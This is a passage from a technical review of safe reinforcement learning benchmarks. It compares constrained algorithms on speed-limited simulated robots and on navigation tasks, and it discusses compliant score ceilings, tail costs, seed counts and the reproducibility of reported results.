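The IP3O paper tested its algorithm on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer with a cost budget of 25 and reports good returns within that budget. FOCOPS and PCPO had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but struggled to find compliant policies. In the SafePO comparison, however, both complied on these two robots, and PCPO had the lowest returns of all eight algorithms. The IP3O paper gives its results only as charts, with no table of returns and costs, and doesn't state the number of seeds, so it is hard to judge how serious the violations are. IP3O's compliance also depends on tuning. On HalfCheetah and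 Humanoid, it stayed within the budget with α at 0.5, but with α at 0.1 it had higher returns and often exceeded the budget.

Off-policy algorithms also drift towards actions whose cost they underestimate. They favour actions that a network estimates will have low future cost, and some of those estimates are low only because the network is wrong. COX-Q, from Li and colleagues, counters this by pooling the predictions of several cost networks and discarding the lowest. While gathering data, it also shifts each action towards higher estimated return, and shortens the shift if the estimated cost would go over budget.

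In tests with 10 seeds on four robots, COX-Q soon reached test costs near zero and learned from far less data than the on-policy algorithms. Its training cost stayed close to the budget on every robot, whereas rival methods went higher on at least one. Removing parts of the algorithm showed that the pooled predictions accounted for most of the gain in return and that the exploration rule mainly controlled the training cost.

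Li and colleagues could find no settings that made ORAC, one of the rival methods, stable on the velocity tasks, so they compared against a version rebuilt around their own cost networks. ORAC's code was not public, so it is unclear whether the instability came from the algorithm or from their implementation of it.

SGPC, from Liu and colleagues, modifies the policy update. For each stored state, it tries 15 small random changes to the policy's action. If one lowers the predicted cost enough, the update pulls the policy towards it. A second multiplier sets the strength of this pull. Unlike ν, it never shrinks, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy exceeds the budget again. Liu and colleagues added SGPC to SAC and to TD3, another standard off-policy algorithm, and tested on five robots with five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed.

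Among the results within budget, a version of SGPC had the highest return on four of the five robots. The exception was Hopper, where CUP had a return of 1,386 at a cost of 10.9, and SAC with SGPC had a return of 1,121 at a cost of 4.0. The older off-policy methods were also worst at staying within the budget on Hopper, and the table gives their average costs there at three budgets. CVPO (Constrained Variational Policy Optimization) is an off-policy method that limits each update with a trust region.

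| Method | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 32.7 | 22.6 | 17.1 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 390.2 | 7.3 | 72.9 |
| SAC with PID | 58.1 | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| TD3 with PID | 79.4 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| CVPO | 2.0 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| SAC with SGPC | 0.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| TD3 with SGPC | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At a budget of 5, TD3-Lagrangian failed on every seed. Its cost averaged 390 with a standard deviation of 118, which is too small for any of the five policies to have complied. At a budget of 25, its cost averaged 72.9 with a standard deviation of 111, so one or two bad seeds could account for the excess. SGPC can fail too. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of candidate actions, including the unchanged one, from 16 to 64, the Hopper cost of SAC with SGPC rose from 4.0 to 41.9. It was 18.9 with 256 candidates and 1.0 with 1,024. They used 16 for all the robots. SGPC's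 advantage on Hopper is large, but five seeds are too few to measure it well.

### Which findings hold across papers

Running several implementations of an algorithm on the same task helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its code. Ji and colleagues did this with SafePO and two older libraries, RL-Safety-Algorithms and Safety Starter Agents (which OpenAI released with Safety Gym). On Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72 per cent of PPO's return in SafePO and 7 per cent in Safety Starter Agents. CPO earned 71 per cent in SafePO, 36 per cent in RL-Safety-Algorithms and 5 per cent in Safety Starter Agents. These gaps are far larger than any between algorithms within SafePO. The return of 471 in the FOCOPS paper is about 9 per cent of PPO's, so it looks much more like the result of a weak implementation or a bad setting than a limit of the Lagrangian method.

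FOCOPS's results were more consistent between implementations on most robots. On Humanoid, its original code earned 73 per cent of PPO's return and SafePO's version earned 71 per cent. On Swimmer, the original code earned 68 per cent and stayed within the budget, but SafePO's version earned 47 per cent and exceeded the budget by 30 per cent. SafePO's failure on Swimmer evidently comes from its implementation of FOCOPS.

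Training length and settings also affect the results. CPO met the budget on all six robots in SafePO but exceeded it on four of five in tests by Liu and colleagues, with an average cost of 61.1 on Hopper. Liu and colleagues note that on-policy methods may need more than the one to three million steps they allowed. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the FOCOPS setting λ from 1.5 to 0.1 halved the return on Walker2d. They chose 1.5 using the same six robots on which they compared the algorithms, which gives FOCOPS some advantage over methods with fewer tuned settings.

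The ranking of FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO therefore varies between studies. FOCOPS came first on most robots in 2020 and on none in 2023, and by 2025 another group could not get it to stay within the limit on two robots where it had done so before.

TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget on four of six robots in the FOCOPS paper and on two of six in SafePO, although the two used different costs. Several groups report that under plain Lagrangian methods, the cost swings above and below the budget during training. A PID multiplier reduced these swings in SafePO but did not always keep the cost within budget in the SGPC tests. Both 2026 papers report that off-policy methods can reach good returns in fewer steps than on-policy ones but need extra protection against underestimated or fluctuating costs. However, each paper introduces an algorithm with such protection, and neither group tuned the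 older methods as thoroughly as its own.

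## How much a good score shows

The NeurIPS reviewer objected that speed raises both reward and cost in Zhang and colleagues' tasks. The objection also applies to Safety-Gymnasium's version, where the reward formula and the speed threshold determine the highest return a robot can earn while staying within the speed limit. A short calculation therefore shows what is left to optimise.

### The compliant ceiling

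Suppose a robot moves forward at exactly the speed threshold for 1,000 steps, never falls and pays no effort penalty. Its cost is zero, and its return, the compliant ceiling, is

$$1{,}000\times(w\,v_{\text{lim}}+h),$$

where *v*ₗᵢₘ is the speed threshold, *w* the weight on forward speed and *h* the survival bonus per step. Gymnasium gives HalfCheetah a weight of 1 and no bonus, so its ceiling at the v1 threshold is 3,210. For Hopper, MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, a separate library's version of the robot, uses a weight of 1 and a bonus of 1, which makes the ceiling 1,740. Its effort penalty is tiny: full torque on all three joints for a whole episode would cost 3 points. Humanoid has a weight of 1.25 and a bonus of 5. For the other robots, the calculation assumes the standard weight of 1, with a bonus of 1 for Walker2d and Ant and none for Swimmer.

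The budget of 25 speeding steps barely raises these ceilings. A HalfCheetah that ran at twice the threshold for 25 steps would gain about 80 points and a Hopper about 19, and no robot would gain more than 2.5 per cent of its ceiling. The table compares the ceilings with the best compliant returns that Ji and colleagues report for the algorithms in SafePO.

| Robot | Compliant ceiling | Return for standing still all episode | Best compliant return in SafePO | Share of ceiling |
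|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,740 | 1,000 | 1,716 | 99% |
| Humanoid | 6,769 | 5,000 | 6,621 | 98% |
| Walker2d | 3,342 | 1,000 | 3,210 | 96% |
| Ant | 3,622 | 1,000 | 3,297 | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,210 | 0 | 3,337 | 104% |
| Swimmer | 228 | 0 | 109 | 48% |

On the first four robots, the best policies already score close to the maximum. A new algorithm could add at most about 43 points to the Hopper record, even if it used the whole budget. Ant has a little more room for improvement, though some of its shortfall may come from effort and sideways motion. A compliant robot can still improve its score by holding its speed just under the threshold, staying upright and saving effort.

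The ceiling also changes how to read scores given as a fraction of PPO's. Ji and colleagues note that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98 per cent on the velocity tasks while losing 45 per cent of the reward. With Swimmer left out, a policy exactly at the ceiling would lose about 38 per cent on average, compared with about 46 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian, so the speed limit itself accounts for most of the lost reward.

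HalfCheetah's score of 3,337, from PPO with a PID multiplier, should be impossible. The agent averaged only 1.09 speeding steps per episode, so to earn the 127 points above the ceiling, the robot would have had to exceed the limit by more than 100 metres per second in about one step. The older v0 threshold is lower, which makes the gap larger. The experiment may have used a higher threshold than the documentation lists. If the threshold was half the average speed of the PPO agent in the same results, it would be at least 3.5 metres per second, which would easily allow a score of 3,337. If so, the thresholds for the other robots may also have differed, and their shares of the ceiling are less certain than they look. The v0 thresholds can't explain the Hopper or Walker2d scores either, since their v0 ceilings are only 1,373 and 2,708.

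On Swimmer, unconstrained PPO's score of 121 is a better reference than the ceiling of 228, which no algorithm in the comparison came near, with or without a constraint. A score of 121 means an average speed of about 0.12 metres per second, roughly half the threshold of 0.2282. PPO still broke the limit on 171 steps per episode, because the snake surges and slows as it bends. PPO with a PID multiplier reached 90 per cent of the unconstrained score within the budget.

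For Humanoid, the survival bonus hides most of the differences between algorithms. Staying upright earns 74 per cent of the ceiling, and although balancing is hard to learn, it has little to do with obeying a speed limit. The best compliant policy scored 6,621 and the worst 5,864, a gap of 11 per cent. If neither robot fell, subtracting the bonus leaves 1,621 and 864, so the worse policy earned only about half as much for moving. Papers could make such gaps visible by reporting average forward speed and episode length alongside return.

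### What the tasks leave out

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, introduced an algorithm that copies episodes with high return and acceptable cost and steers away from the rest. They tested it on navigation and velocity tasks. In an appendix, they judged the velocity tasks less challenging because they have no external obstacles or random elements, which is a common complaint. All the algorithms they tried learned well on the velocity tasks.

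The policy also observes, more or less, the quantity it has to limit. According to Gymnasium, one of the 17 numbers in HalfCheetah's observation is the forward velocity of its front tip. The threshold never changes, so the policy has to learn a single cut-off. The hard part is finding joint torques that keep the next reading below the cut-off without slowing the robot too much. In a navigation task, the policy also has to work out from its sensors where the hazards are.

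The 0-or-1 cost is a crude proxy for damage because it ignores how far a robot exceeds the speed threshold. A robot moving at twice the threshold has four times the kinetic energy of one moving at the threshold. The cost doesn't push an algorithm to keep its violations small, and it doesn't show how large they were.

It is unknown whether any of this carries over to real robots. Ji and colleagues concede that their results may transfer poorly to complex safety-critical applications, and they leave trials on physical robots to future work. They also say their tasks do not fully cover constraints that matter when people and machines work together. A speed limit near people would presumably depend on where the people are, which a single fixed threshold cannot represent.

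The main argument for the tasks is that they are simple enough to isolate how well an algorithm handles the constraint. If a robot scores badly on a navigation task, it may have failed to balance reward against cost, or it may never have learned to find the goal. Ordinary algorithms easily learn to run on HalfCheetah, so if a policy always exceeds the speed limit or barely moves, the problem is probably in how the algorithm handles the constraint. The overlap between reward and cost that bothered the reviewer also lets a reader compute the best possible score, which is much harder for a course with randomly placed hazards.

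### Results under stricter criteria

The tasks also look less easy when researchers replace average cost with a stricter test. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, published in October, looked at the worst episodes. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, sorted the episode costs from lowest to highest, and averaged the last ten:

$$\text{tail cost}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100}C_{(i)}.$$

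If a policy never speeds in 90 episodes and speeds for 100 steps in each of the other ten, its average cost is 10, well within the usual budget of 25, but its tail cost is 100. Tetteh and Fleming called a method safe on a task only if the tail cost was at most 25 for every training seed.

They tested four of the six robots, mostly with three seeds and a million training steps. They ran PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and their own off-policy method, OQ-SAC, which explores optimistically and penalises actions according to the worst quarter of their predicted future costs. In the table, each return comes with the average cost and then the tail cost in brackets.

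| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,146 (548; 581) | 3,255 (308; 597) | 2,868 (0; 0) |
| Hopper | 517 (7.5; 18) | 1,164 (70; 97) | 877 (0.1; 1.0) |
| Ant | 171 (4.1; 15) | 2,909 (2.9; 6.1) | 2,656 (0.9; 0.9) |
| Walker2d | 551 (52; 54) | 1,273 (1.6; 6.8) | 1,617 (2.4; 10.7) |

PPO-Lagrangian failed on at least one seed for each of the four robots, but this is weaker evidence about rare bad episodes than it sounds. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its average cost was also over budget, so it would have failed the ordinary criterion too. On Ant, the reported average and spread over three seeds imply that the worst seed's cost was only a few units above 25. The Ant policies were also barely trained. Their reward was 171, compared with 1,000 for standing still for a full episode and 3,222 for PPO-Lagrangian in SafePO.

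On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian came within 2 per cent of the compliant ceiling, yet its policies were speeding on more than half of all steps. They had apparently learned to run at about the speed limit but not to stay within it. The test procedure may have contributed. During training, the algorithm limits the cost of a policy that adds random noise to its actions, but Tetteh and Fleming removed the noise for testing. A robot that runs slightly faster without the noise could go from a few speeding steps to hundreds.

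SAC-Lagrangian failed differently. Over 200 test episodes, one of its HalfCheetah policies had costs that fell into a low group and a high group, and 85 episodes had costs above 250, ten times the budget. Every episode begins from almost the same pose, so small differences at the start were enough to determine whether a run was compliant or fast. Evidently, a policy can behave unpredictably even in a task without random hazards.

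OQ-SAC passed on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five for Walker2d, where the other seed had a tail cost of 28.3. Neither of its two special parts seems essential, since versions missing either one also passed on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming set its cost multiplier by hand for each robot, which may account for some of its success. In a single-seed test, they also trained the Lagrangian methods against tighter budgets of 10 and 5. This made SAC-Lagrangian safe on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, but its HalfCheetah return was only 1,693, about half the ceiling.

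A policy can also be useless despite having a safe cost tail. OQ-SAC's Hopper return of 877 is less than the robot would get by standing still for the whole episode. WCSAC, an older method that also penalises the cost tail, passed on every Ant seed with an average return of −683.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, went further and set the budget at zero. Like Ganai and colleagues, they object to positive budgets for serious violations, though they accept them for wear and tear or battery use. With a zero budget, the multiplier in a Lagrangian method can rise but never fall, because average cost cannot go below zero. An algorithm that becomes too cautious then cannot correct itself by lowering the penalty.

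Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires each update to achieve a fixed share of it, 75 per cent in the main experiments. It uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. CPO, by contrast, can spend long periods optimising only for lower cost. Wagner and colleagues trained agents on two velocity tasks, Hopper and Swimmer, for 20 million steps with five seeds. They measured the share of episodes with no violations, and a "safe reward" that counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero.

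| Method | Hopper: safe reward | Hopper: clean episodes | Swimmer: safe reward | Swimmer: clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 860 | 100% | 48 | 98% |
| CPO | 880 | 100% | −3.8 | 99% |
| CUP | 1,000 | 72% | 34 | 90% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 510 | 58% | 18 | 57% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 72 | 60% | 1.3 | 33% |

SB-TRPO is the only method in the table that did reasonably well on both robots. P3O, a penalty-based variant of PPO, did better on Swimmer, with an average return of 110 and a cost of just 0.22, but its return on Hopper was also only 110.

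In principle, a zero budget should hardly matter, because a policy can reach the compliant ceiling without speeding. Hopper's ceiling is still 1,740, about twice what SB-TRPO and CPO earned with a zero budget. CPO earned 1,713 on Hopper in SafePO with a budget of 25, but the budget is probably not the whole reason for the drop. When Wagner and colleagues raised it to 15 for the older methods, those methods became much less safe on the velocity tasks without earning substantially more. The scores from Wagner and colleagues also come from episodes recorded during training, when random noise in the actions could make a Hopper fall. Whatever the cause, the zero-budget scores leave far more room for improvement than the SafePO scores do.

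### Navigation tasks and CRAX

Safety-Gymnasium's own navigation tasks separate algorithms more clearly. In CarGoal1, a simulated car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Of the eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested, four stayed within the budget, with returns from 6.4 to 18.5. In CarButton1, where the car has to press the correct buttons, only two stayed within the budget, and the higher of their returns was 0.11. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 15.7, so none of the algorithms had learned to do the task safely.

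A good score on the velocity tasks is a poor guide to performance on navigation tasks. PPO with a PID multiplier had the highest return within the cost limit on three of the six speed-limited robots, but on CarGoal1 it had the lowest return and the highest cost of all eight algorithms. Ji and colleagues observe more generally that second-order methods such as CPO, which use curvature information to choose each update, get lower returns on the velocity tasks but do better on navigation.

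Rare bad episodes are also worst in navigation tasks. No method in Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison had a safe tail on any of four navigation tasks. Tail costs ranged from 76 to 475, and average returns never exceeded 8. They also trained OQ-SAC on a simpler task with different numbers of hazards. Between one hazard and 16, the return fell from 27.9 to 6.8 and the tail cost rose from 40.9 to 397. The trend was not smooth, and a single seed is weak evidence, but the results fit the view that hazards make a task harder to do safely. However, a task can't be used to rank methods when all of them fail it.

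Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, offer a middle course. CRAX is a benchmark that came out in June 2026, with eight tasks at three difficulty levels each. It keeps a velocity task, including its 0-or-1 cost, and adds other constraints on movement:

- Height has a humanoid move forward under a low ceiling, with a cost that grows as it rises above the limit.
- Pathway has a walker avoid randomly placed zones on the ground, with a cost that grows the further a foot goes into one.
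- Lift has a many-legged robot walk while keeping certain feet off the floor, with one more foot restricted at each level.

These tasks still focus on gait but remove some of the simplicity that critics object to. In Pathway, for instance, the robot has to time its steps to a layout it has not seen before, and a shallow violation counts less than a deep one.

No algorithm was best across all 24 combinations of task and level. P3O had the highest return within budget on eight and FOCOPS on six. FOCOPS did best on navigation and a robot-arm task, and worst on Lift, Height and Pathway. PPO-Lagrangian was within budget in 96 per cent of cases but had the best return in only two. Unconstrained PPO stayed within budget on two of the eight easiest tasks, so the constraints do not always matter.

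CRAX runs on graphics processors, and at its peak it simulated 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. That speed made it practical to check how many seeds a comparison needs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the average score. It narrowed to ±40 per cent with three seeds and ±22 per cent with five, and improved little after that. The numbers may differ for the Safe Velocity tasks, but margins of that size would exceed most of the gaps between the leading algorithms there. CRAX is still a simulation, so it doesn't settle whether results transfer to real robots.
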